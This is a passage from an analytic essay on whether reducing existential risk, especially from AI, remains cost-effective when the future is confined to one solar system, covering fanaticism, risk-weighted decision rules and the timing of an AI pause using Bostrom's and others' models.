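People alive now are a narrow group, and many people who reject arguments about billions of years still care about their grandchildren. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* describes a study by Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities on whether reducing existential risk is the most cost-effective cause if only the next few generations count. She includes everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years but nothing after that, and assumes that the population stays near its present size.

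Duffy imagines twelve versions of a $100 million project. They differ in how likely the project is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how much risk it removes if it succeeds. She measures risk in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The table shows some of her results.

| Use of money | Expected risk removed per $1 billion | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
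| Risk project, 20% chance of any effect | 0.2 basis points | 13 |
| Bednets | | 19 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens, low value on hens | | 73 |
| Risk project, 90% chance of any effect | 1.6 basis points | 188 |
| The same, with larger effects | 7.2 basis points | 844 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens, high value on hens | | 1,132 |

The risk projects in the last two such rows also have a 90% chance of doing good if they have any effect, compared with only 55% in the top row. Duffy found one project thousands of times better than bednets, but it removed 567 basis points per $1 billion, which she considers implausible. Her more believable projects range from slightly worse than bednets to about 40 times better.

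The comparison also depends on the donor's attitude to risk. If a project has a 45% chance of doing harm, a donor who is even slightly reluctant to make things worse can prefer to do nothing. A donor who worries more about the worst outcomes, such as extinction, would give extra weight to projects that reduce those risks. Even then, Duffy finds that campaigns for hens compete with most or all of the plausible risk-reduction projects.

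### Worth its cost, or the best use of money

Duffy's results don't contradict Shulman and Thornley's, because a project can be worth far more than it costs and still be a poor choice for a donor who has something better to fund. According to a commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, cutting existential risk by one percentage point passes an American cost-benefit analysis if it costs less than $16.5 trillion. To save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, it has to cost less than $234 billion, which is lower by a factor of 70.

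The next table converts the guesses about effectiveness into the same unit and applies both tests. It assumes that each further reduction costs as much as the first.

| Whose guess | Cost per percentage point | Worth it for the United States | Beats GiveWell's charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy's plausible projects | $14 billion to $500 billion | Yes | Yes, below $234 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 trillion | Yes | No |
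| Shulman and Thornley | $4 trillion | Yes | No |
| Jones, first dollars spent | $90 trillion | No | No |

Shulman and Thornley's package costs about a quarter of what the United States should be willing to pay for it, but 17 times what a donor who counts only present lives should pay. The US government could therefore be right to fund the package even if such an American donor is right to buy bednets instead.

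Each further percentage point will also cost more as people fund the best projects. The commenter thinks the first point might cost $10 billion and the next over $100 billion. A donor could therefore prefer AI safety when the field is small and bednets once it has grown, without changing their moral views. The government has a much higher limit, so it could keep spending long after that donor had stopped.

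### What this case cannot support

Counting only present people limits how much any reduction in extinction risk is worth. Lowering the risk by 10^-8 saves 3.4 American lives in expectation, which justifies spending $34 million if each life is valued at $10 million. If we also count future people, using the middle solar-system value of 10^27 lives, the same reduction saves 10^19 lives in expectation and would justify almost any sacrifice.

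Shulman and Thornley regard this ceiling as an advantage. They think a government that accepted the larger total would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back useful technologies for the sake of tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not put up with this for long. Policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis require people to pay for little beyond what is already in their own interest.

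Counting only people alive now or soon does leave some projects unfunded. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would save almost nobody alive today, though it might save the whole future. To address this, Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of later generations. If Americans would give $5 each per year, refuges would receive $1.65 billion a year.

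They expect this approach to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that gave the distant future enormous weight, because the cheapest measures achieve most of the reduction, and a measure can remove less risk when others are already in place. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape remove half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the chance that an escape ends in disaster, the same laboratories remove only a quarter of a point.

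That reasoning is strongest for near-term dangers. Jones assumes that an average American has about 40 years left, and so would lose 30 years of life to a catastrophe 10 years from now but only 10 to a catastrophe 30 years from now. People alive today would lose almost no years of life to a slow loss of control that ended in disaster a century from now, so a government that counted only them would have little reason to prevent it.

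## Why a small chance of the cosmos can still decide the sum

People who count the distant future rarely know whether it will stay around one star. The solar-system baseline gives the stakes for someone who is certain that it will, but for someone who only doubts that expansion will happen, the stakes can be almost as large as if it were guaranteed.

### How little probability the cosmos needs

Let the value of a future around the Sun be 1, let R be the value of a cosmic future on the same scale, and let q be the probability that civilisation expands. Expected value is then qR + (1 − q), and the cosmos supplies this share of it:

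**share = qR ÷ (qR + 1 − q)**

The cosmos supplies more than half of the expected value whenever q is above about 1 ÷ R. Newberry's printed totals for biological people give R = 10^18, so the threshold for q is about 10^-18. With the corrected ratio of about 10^24, the threshold is about 10^-24. The table also includes R = 550, the earlier result for equally full stars when a cancelling event comes once every thousand years on average.

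| Probability of expansion | Share if R = 550 | Share if R = 10^18 | Share if R = 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 85% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 36% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10^-18 | Almost 0 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 10^-24 | Almost 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |

Ordinary doubt about interstellar travel therefore hardly changes the sum. Lowering q from 80% to 8% makes the expected future ten times smaller, while certain confinement would make it about 10^24 times smaller. For the solar system to contribute as much to the sum as the cosmos does, q would have to fall to about 10^-24, and it is hard to see how anyone could become that certain. Suppose a physicist proves that settlement is impossible, but one such proof in a million contains a fatal mistake. Then q could still be around one in a million, 10^18 times too high.

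An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of settlers building Dyson spheres, or travelling at 80% of light speed, might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney considered this overconfident, and he seems right, since known physics appears to allow both.

The column for R = 550 is an exception only if the hazard rate is known. In that case, a q below about 0.2% is enough for the solar system to supply most of the value. If there is a 1% chance that the rate is a thousand times lower, q has to fall below about 1 in 70 billion.

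### Tarsney's minimum probabilities

Tarsney asked how much confidence in expansion his case for longtermism needs. He returned to the choice between spending $1 million on existential risk (L) and on public health (N), and divided his confidence between models with and without interstellar settlement. He set minimum probabilities instead of guessing a full probability distribution for each input, and thought that anyone who went below those minimums would be overconfident.

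His minimum probability of settlement is 1 in 1,000. If settlement happens, he gives a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 to a hazard rate of 10^-6 per year or less, at least 1 in a million to 10^25 digital minds around each star, and at least 1 in 100 to travel at 80% of light speed. The remaining probability goes to unfavourable values, including a hazard rate of 10^-3. L beats N if L is worth more than one valon.

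| Favourable possibilities included | Joint probability | L is worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement only | 10^-3 | 0.000012 valons |
| Settlement and a low hazard rate | 10^-6 | 47 valons |
| Settlement and digital minds | 10^-9 | 1,110 valons |
| Settlement, a low hazard rate and digital minds | 10^-12 | 1.6 × 10^11 valons |

A small chance of settlement adds almost nothing to the sum by itself, because a civilisation that lasts about a thousand years reaches few stars. It matters only when combined with a small chance that the civilisation is very safe or very populous. Adding the faster ships barely changes the last row.

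A small chance of filling just one solar system could also decide the sum. In the earlier calculation for 2 × 10^23 digital minds, L was worth about 150 million valons at a hazard rate of 10^-3, even with a thousand-year delay. A one-in-a-million chance of that future is worth 150 valons, three times as much as the second row.

### One choice under several rules

All this assumes that people should maximise expected value. That assumption matters for a funder with $1 billion, who could either save about 250,000 lives with bednets or buy a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, using Greaves and MacAskill's figure. Maximising expected value favours AI safety if preventing the catastrophe would save more than 25 billion lives.

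The money would still almost certainly prevent nothing. Letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide a choice is called fanaticism. According to the post *Paper summary*, Greaves and MacAskill consider it one of the most pressing objections to their view.

Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on extreme possibilities. The method ranks each option's payoffs from worst to best, removes a probability μ from each end, and compares the averages of what is left. If μ* is the smallest μ that changes the choice, the measure is 1 − 2μ*. A result very close to 1 means the choice depends on very improbable outcomes.

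For the billion-dollar choice, μ* is almost exactly 10^-5 whether the future fills Earth, the solar system or the cosmos. Removing that much probability eliminates the whole benefit of AI safety, while removing slightly less leaves a chance of saving a future large enough to make AI safety the better choice. The baseline changes the probability of the payoff. If q is 1%, the money has a 10^-7 chance of saving a cosmic future. A funder who ignored any chance below one in a million would ignore the cosmic future but still count the solar system, provided people were likely to settle it, and would still choose AI safety.

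A $100 donor following the same rule would choose bednets, because the donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is only 10^-12. Yet ten million such donors would together achieve as much as the funder. Tarsney's example falls between the two in cost, but he is far less optimistic about what money can do. He thinks L's advantage could depend on a joint probability of 10^-18 or less, or of 10^-8 or more with more favourable inputs.

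The answer also depends on whether "outcome" means what the money achieves or what happens to the world. If it means what happens to the world, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% without the spending and 0.099% with it, and a rule that ignores one-in-a-million outcomes would still count both.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in a paper summarised by the Global Priorities Institute, rejects three arguments against longtermism that rely on small probabilities. The first is that existential risks are too improbable to count, and the second is that each person's chance of making a difference is too small. The third, which she calls the Small Future Argument, is that too few future people remain once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. On the inputs used here, she is right to reject the third, because the 10^14 lives on Earth are 4,000 times the number needed.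 Under Tarsney's much lower estimate of what money achieves, those lives would not be enough.

Suppose value has a ceiling, so that n lives are worth n ÷ (n + K). This value grows almost in proportion to n while n is far below K, but never exceeds 1. If K is 10^15, a solar system with 10^27 lives and a cosmos with 10^54 are both worth almost exactly 1. R is then about 1, so the cosmos supplies only a share q of the sum, and losing the other stars barely reduces the sum. AI safety is worth 10^-5, about 40,000 times as much as bednets at 2.5 × 10^-10.

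If K is 10^40, the solar system is far below the ceiling and R is 10^13. A ceiling therefore keeps the cosmos from deciding the sum only if it is low enough for one solar system to come close to it. Manheim argues that value in a physically bounded universe is finite, but if the limit is as high as the whole cosmos can hold, the cosmos could still decide the sum.

Some theories of risk aversion weight an improbable gain by less than its probability. Suppose the funder squares the probability of doing at least a given amount of good, so that 10^-5 becomes 10^-10. AI safety then matches bednets only if the future holds at least 2.5 × 10^15 lives. The Earth baseline of 10^14 lives is below that threshold, but the low solar-system value of 2 × 10^19 is well above it. This funder would therefore favor AI safety if people can spread beyond Earth, even if they can never leave the solar system.

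The cosmos would still account for most of the risk-weighted value unless q were below about 10^-12, because a large enough payoff can always make up for squaring a probability. Taking the logarithm of the number of lives saved would rule out AI safety on every baseline, but it would also make saving a billion lives less than twice as good as saving 100,000.

The risk aversion discussed so far concerns the funder's own contribution. Someone who is risk-averse about the fate of the world would instead square the probability that the world avoids catastrophe, which the spending raises from 99.9% to 99.901%. Squaring that probability roughly doubles the value of AI safety.

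**Penalties for huge influence.** The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people should be suspicious of any claim that they can affect vast numbers of others. If N people exist, few of them can affect all N, so the probability of being one of them should fall as N rises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later called this a leverage penalty.

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed and the philosopher John Leslie developed, leads to a similar penalty. It treats you as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. About 10^11 people have lived so far. Being this early would be unremarkable if 2 × 10^11 people ever live, but extraordinarily unlikely if 10^27 do, so your early position is evidence for a small future.

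In this calculation, a future with R times as many people becomes R times less probable relative to the smaller one. R cancels, so the cosmos again supplies a share q of the expected total. The same penalty applies to the solar system. If someone initially considers totals of 2 × 10^11 and 10^27 people equally likely, the expected number of future lives falls to about 3 × 10^11, and replacing 10^27 with 10^54 doesn't change that. AI safety would still save about 12 times as many lives as bednets, but neither the solar system nor the cosmos would matter much.

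Few people accept the premise. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, multiplies the probability of the larger future by R and cancels the penalty exactly. It is also unclear who belongs in the draw. Digital minds make up most of the larger totals, and if they don't belong, their number is no evidence against a future full of them.

The next table gives new calculations for the billion-dollar choice, with R = 10^24.

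| Rule | The solar system supplies most of the value if q is below | AI safety beats bednets if the future exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10^-24 | 2.5 × 10^10 lives |
| Ignoring tails of one in a million | 10% | 2.8 × 10^10 lives |
| Ceiling with K = 10^15 | 50% | 2.5 × 10^10 lives |
| Squaring probabilities | 10^-12 | 2.5 × 10^15 lives |
| Doomsday argument | 50% | 2.5 × 10^10 expected lives |

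The solar-system baseline can determine the stakes for people who ignore unlikely, extreme outcomes or put a low ceiling on value. For people who square probabilities, it can reverse the choice that the Earth baseline would give. It hardly matters to people who maximise expected value, because the cosmos contributes far more to the sum, or to people who accept the doomsday argument, because large futures of every kind then count for little.

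### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Its main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, and spending it on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option. He also defends a version with only finite payoffs, in which any guaranteed benefit is worse than a tiny chance of some large enough benefit.

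He doesn't trust the intuition against this, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

The philosopher Bradley Monton also objects that people live only once and make too few choices to expect any long shot to succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so if all of them maximise expected value, some long shots will succeed. This reply is weaker for AI safety than for most causes, because ten million donations to prevent the same takeover succeed or fail together rather than as separate gambles.

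His better arguments begin with a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. AI safety doesn't dominate bednets if we count only the money's effects, since bednets are sure to save someone. But the total value of the world also includes everything the funder can't affect, such as past lives and any life in other galaxies, and nobody knows what that is worth.

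If this background uncertainty is wide enough, 250,000 extra lives hardly change the chance of reaching any particular total, and a small chance of an enormous gain changes it more. For the bell-like but heavy-tailed distribution that Wilkinson uses, the spread has to be at least

**certain benefit ÷ small probability = 250,000 ÷ 10^-5 = 25 billion lives**

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe could easily be wider than that, which would make AI safety the better choice even for someone who rejects expected value. For Tarsney's L, the spread would have to be about 1.7 × 10^16 lives. Tarsney suspects real uncertainty is wide enough to make reducing existential risk mandatory when it has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

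Wilkinson uses the same mathematics against people who reject fanaticism. Their choice between a safe and a risky option can depend on how uncertain they are about life in ancient Egypt, which neither option affects. The result is stranger if they are uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation and could resolve that uncertainty by studying it. They may have to prefer the risky option now while knowing that they would stop preferring it whatever they discovered.

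In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that the general principles behind such arguments also conflict with fanaticism. Restricted versions support it, but the restrictions then need justification. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson maintains that the Egyptian argument survives these objections.

### A paradox with no cheap way out

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to settle whether a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should decide a choice. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades,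 you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

There are three ways to respond. You can be timid and refuse some trade, however large the next prize is, or be reckless and accept every trade. You can also give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas focus on the first two.

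Timidity has odd results even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10^10 happy years would bring you very close to the ceiling on value, and you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you either those years or an hour of misery. The second gives you either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. You would have to prefer the first, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years. Tail-ignoring rules avoid this, but near their threshold they can treat a chance of creating 10^80 lives as no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

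A ceiling on total value also makes the value of saving lives here depend on what happens far away. If other civilisations already live well across the cosmos, total value may be so close to the ceiling that saving everyone in the solar system would add almost nothing. That is hard to accept, since the happiness of those civilisations does nothing for people here.

Recklessness causes trouble when infinite value is possible. If any finite benefit is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough finite one, it is also worse than a tiny chance of an infinite one. In the share formula, an infinite R gives a share of 100% for every q above zero. The cosmic baseline then becomes irrelevant, just as the solar-system baseline was irrelevant next to the cosmic one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but keep spending nearly everything on research into infinite value, because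 they can never be certain that it will fail.

They note that this may not change much today, since a flourishing civilisation is probably best placed to find infinite value if it exists, so AI safety could remain a good choice. But its main purpose would then be to preserve a remote chance of infinite value, and the people whom a takeover would kill would hardly affect the calculation.

Some philosophers avoid taking either side. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), responds to the paradox by treating formal decision theory as a tool people can set aside when it gives bad results. The warning is sensible, but a funder who sets the theory aside still needs a way to divide the money. Tarsney's later work, summarised by the Global Priorities Institute, favours "permissivism", the view that preferences are incomplete and neither fanatical nor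 anti-fanatical.

Being unsure which moral view is correct doesn't necessarily prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility across moral theories, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes them reckless. A funder who is 99% sure that value has a ceiling can still end up basing their priorities on a small chance of settling the cosmos.

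### Bargaining before knowing the size of the future

People can also handle moral uncertainty by imagining a negotiation between their values. The computer engineer Wei Dai used this idea in 2014 to argue that astronomical waste might deserve little weight if the universe turns out to be small.

Suppose a donor with $100 cares about both the total number of good lives and the people alive now. Each concern has its own negotiator, who controls $50. Neither negotiator knows yet whether the future will fill one solar system or the cosmos, and they consider both equally likely.

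The negotiator for total lives offers to give up all $50 if the future proves to be confined to one star, in return for an extra $10 if it proves cosmic. The negotiator for present people should accept, because they would then have $100 to spend on people alive now in the first case and $40 in the second, an average of $70 instead of $50. The negotiator for total lives also gains from the trade, as long as a dollar does more than five times as much good in a cosmic future as in a confined one.

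This would reduce the weight of future lives far more than losing the other stars does in an expected-value calculation. The solar system could still hold 10^27 lives, but the negotiator representing them would have traded away all influence over the money. Wei Dai originally compared our universe with possible universes that have far greater resources, so in that version even the cosmic baseline might be too small to matter much.

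The obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. Once people know that the future is small, keeping it only works against the concern for total lives. The argument therefore works only for those who think they should honour agreements they would have made before they knew the future's size. Wei Dai's follow-up, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument.

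But nobody knows whether civilisation can settle other stars, so a foundation could still make such a deal in practice. It could promise to move money from long-term projects to bednets if evidence of confinement grows, and from bednets to long-term projects if self-copying machines start to look feasible. Even if confinement became certain, some of the money might go to AI safety, because the negotiator for people alive now has reason to prevent a takeover that could kill them.

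## Whether a smaller future changes the choice between safety and speed

Slower AI development could leave more time to make the technology safe, but everyone would wait longer for its benefits. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He was considering a civilisation that could spread across a supercluster of galaxies. A civilisation with only one star has far less to lose, but the delay worth accepting for the same reduction in risk turns out not to change.

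### Why the number of stars cancels

Suppose the future would hold N people at every moment for L years. Starting T years late loses N × T years of life. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by d saves d × N × L. The two are equal when

**T = d × L**

The size of the future, N, cancels out of the comparison because delay and catastrophe both destroy a fraction of the same total. If a galaxy lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, which gives Bostrom's figure of ten million years. If a civilisation could live around the Sun for five billion years, and lost nothing else by waiting, the same reduction would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

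With Newberry's 2 × 10^23 digital minds around the Sun, each year of delay costs 2 × 10^21 lives. With the 2 × 10^15 people who could live in habitats built from the asteroid belt, it costs 2 × 10^13. The exchange rate is 50 million years in both cases. (It would be higher if civilisation were in serious trouble anyway. At a 50% chance of survival, one extra point adds 2% to the expected future, so it is worth twice the delay.)

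Delay has a further downside under the cosmic baseline, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or 1% in 50 million years. The cosmic rate is therefore also about 50 million years per point. It matches the rate for a single solar system by coincidence, since that rate depends on the remaining life of the Sun rather than on how fast space expands.

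The next table applies the formula to Newberry's durations and Ord's yearly loss.

| Future | What delay uses up | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 million years | Time | At least 10,000 years |
| Solar system, 2.5 billion years | Time | 25 million years |
| Solar system, 5 billion years | Time | 50 million years |
| Milky Way only, 2.5 trillion years | Time | 25 billion years |
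| Affectable universe | Mostly galaxies | 50 million years |

The Earth figure is a minimum. People already live here, so waiting loses only the improvement that new technology would bring. A longer delay is acceptable for the Milky Way than for the whole affectable universe, even though the Milky Way is billions of times smaller, because its stars stay together while they burn.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects "a grand strategy of haste" even though each year of delay loses three galaxies. He argues that the relative loss is what matters. By his reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what civilisation achieves in each galaxy, by one part in five billion. Slower ships hardly alter this, since the proportional losses are much the same at any speed from 2% of light speed upwards.

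### Danger during the wait

Delays of millions of years are only affordable if civilisation is safe while it waits. Suppose it faces a background hazard r each year until aligned AI arrives. A delay of T years then costs about rT of the expected future, and one percentage point buys only

**T = 0.01 ÷ r years**

If civilisation has a yearly chance r of ending while it waits, it can expect to last 1 ÷ r years. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, which is ten years at r = 0.001. The other losses from delay, at one part in five billion per year, are negligible, so the answer is the same for the solar system and the cosmos.

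The hazard rate r in this formula should exclude AI risk. Ord's estimates put the risk from everything else at about 7% per century, or r = 0.0007 per year, which makes a percentage point worth about 14 years. If only natural disasters threatened civilisation, r would be closer to one in a million and a percentage point would be worth 10,000 years.

In an interview with Ord, Fitch describes two kinds of danger. State risks last as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, so people should leave that condition quickly. Transition risks come with a particular change, such as the arrival of advanced AI, and need careful management. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs one against the other. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard takes away.

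The following new calculation along those lines assumes that launching advanced AI today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that safety work reduces this risk by a tenth each year, and that a successful launch ends the background hazard.

| Background hazard per year | Delay worth one percentage point | Best time to wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 year | 8 years | 8.7% |
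| 0.001 | 10 years | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 0.0001 | 100 years | 51 years | 0.09% |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 years | 94 years | 0.001% |

Even with almost no background hazard, the best wait is under a century, because by then little AI risk is left to remove. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In this table, such a gamble is rational only when the background hazard is high.

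### People who may not live to see it

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the trade-off between safety and speed is different for people who are already alive. They gain nothing from technology that arrives after they die, so they have a reason to want it soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. He sets aside future generations and asks which launch date would give existing people the most years of life.

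He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, a launch with risk x raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

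A third option is to wait for safety work to reduce the risk. The formula for background danger can also use an individual's risk of death, which at 1 in 40 per year is far higher than most estimates for civilisation. At that rate, cutting AI risk by one percentage point justifies waiting only about five months. For someone with ten years to live, the same cut justifies waiting about five weeks.

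The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best delay. The columns are the risk if AI were launched today.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice for existing people is to wait eight months and launch at a risk of nearly 19%. The best wait for future people, with the same inputs and a hazard of 0.001, is 29 years.

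Bostrom finds that caring less about distant years usually lengthens the ideal wait before deploying AI, while a better quality of life after AI shortens it. Giving priority to the worst off also favours speed, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time. The timing of safety progress matters most. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, because researchers could then test the real system and use it in their work. He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

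### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model gives Haggstrom, who is 58, more reason than most people to want a quick launch, but Bostrom allows that people may care about things other than their own survival.

The main dispute is whether a calculation can leave out things people value besides years of life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of life-years captures neither. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, added that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. The simplest version of the model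 would indeed have favored any such gamble with a better than 3% chance of success.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this outlook as a whole. He treats it as one component of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to study the components separately. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about living citizens than about everyone who might ever exist. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

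Another reader tested how much depends on that indifference by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years. The 10% sacrifice is 112 expected years, nearly three times what an average person has left today, but people would have those years only if the hoped-for medicine worked.

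The same reader pointed out that the 97% limit would also justify killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. That reading is correct, but it makes the figure much less useful as a guide to policy.

Several readers asked about other ways to live longer, such as better medicine or cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in these areas would justify slower AI development. In one of his scenarios with an 80% initial risk, the best pause after AGI lengthens from 6 years to 18 if medicine has already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, which is a serious gap because much of the case for speed depends on AI being the only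 way to live much longer.

A supportive reader made the opposite complaint, that longtermism treats billions of living people as negligible. Confining the future to one solar system does little to address this complaint, as the example of a pause shows.

### A five-year pause

Suppose a five-year pause would lower AI risk from 10% to 9%. The next table shows what share of expected value people lose by waiting and what share they gain from the lower risk. All the figures are new calculations, and those for people alive now use Bostrom's formula.

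| Whose future | Lost by waiting | Gained from lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, no background hazard | One billionth | 1.1% |
| Future people, hazard of 0.0007 | 0.35% | 1.1% |
| Future people, hazard of 0.0069 | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| People alive now, AI gives 1,400 years | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| People alive now, AI gives 60 years | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| People alive now, AI adds no years | Nothing (they gain 1.3%) | 1.0% |

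For future people, the pause is worth it if the background hazard is below about 0.2% per year. The first three rows are the same for the solar system and the cosmos.

If AI would give people alive now 1,400 years of life each, the pause would take about 131 expected years from each of them. At a starting risk of 10%, no five-year pause could make up for that loss, even if it removed the risk completely. A one-point reduction in risk would be enough only if the starting risk were about 90%. If AI would not lengthen lives at all, the pause is worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, because it postpones a possible catastrophe. Jones's calculations about spending on safety are closer to this last case, since they count the years people would lose in a catastrophe but not the extra centuries they would gain if AI went well.

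The size of the future does matter to someone who adds both groups together. If eight billion people each lose 131 years, the total loss is about 10^10 century-long lives. With a hazard of 0.0007, the pause saves 0.7% of all future lives in expectation, which exceeds this loss if the future holds more than 1.5 trillion lives. The Earth baseline of 10^14 lives is well above that threshold, so confinement to one solar system would not reverse the result.

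### What the example needs to know

Nobody has measured how much risk a pause would remove. If a five-year pause lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, safety progress would be only about 2% a year. If progress were 10% a year, the same pause would lower the risk to 5.9%, and future people would benefit from it at any background hazard below about 0.9% per year.

The timing of a pause could matter more than its length. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after AGI, then by 25% a year for another year. A 16-month pause starting when AGI arrives would cut a 10% risk to about 5.2%. On his basic formula, people alive now would gain about 26 expected years of life each, so the pause would benefit them as well as future people. These rates are illustrative, and he offers no data for them. Developers could provide some by recording how quickly they find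 and fix dangerous behaviour in each new system, and whether the fixes still work in the next one.

A useful estimate would also have to compare the pause with what would happen without it. Developers might move to less careful countries or to military projects exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, causing AI to advance suddenly when the pause ended. A short pause might also become permanent. Bostrom thinks a voluntary slowdown by the leading developer carries fewer of these dangers, but it would end when a rival caught up, and he estimates current leads at a few months.

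At a background hazard of 0.0007, the five-year pause in the example would no longer be worthwhile for future people if its chance of backfiring were above about 34%. This assumes that a pause that backfired would raise the risk by one point instead of lowering it.

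## Which AI risks gain or lose weight

The size of the future cancels out of the choice between safety and speed, and it mostly cancels out of rankings of AI's long-term dangers too. If one project protects twice as many future lives as another, it still does when staying around the Sun makes every future 10^24 times smaller.

### When the order can change

A project's value has two parts:

**value = present lives saved + (reduction in risk × future lives at stake)**

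If the number of future lives at stake falls by the same factor for every project, the project that helps future lives most stays the same. The overall ranking can change only if the number falls more for some projects than for others, or if it becomes so small that present lives decide the comparison. For example, an agreement about who may settle Alpha Centauri loses all its value if nobody can go there, but preventing extinction still protects everyone the Sun can support.

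Effects on people alive today determine which AI risks take priority only if the future population is very small. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million of AI safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10^-8, which saves 80 of today's eight billion people in expectation. If the same money could instead save 200 people by protecting hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks, with no effect on the far future, AI safety would still be better as long as more than 12 billion people were yet to live, because 10^-8 of 12 billion is 120, the difference between the two options. The Earth baseline is over 8,000 times larger.

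The changes below apply to someone who is confident that civilisation will stay in the solar system. Someone who maximises expected value and sees even a small chance that it will spread to other stars should mostly keep the ranking of risks that assumes it will.

### AI takeover and other kinds of extinction

A pandemic that killed every human would leave other animals alive, and their descendants might eventually build a civilisation. An AI that had taken control of Earth could prevent that for as long as it lasted. *Not all x-risk is the same*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the size of this difference.

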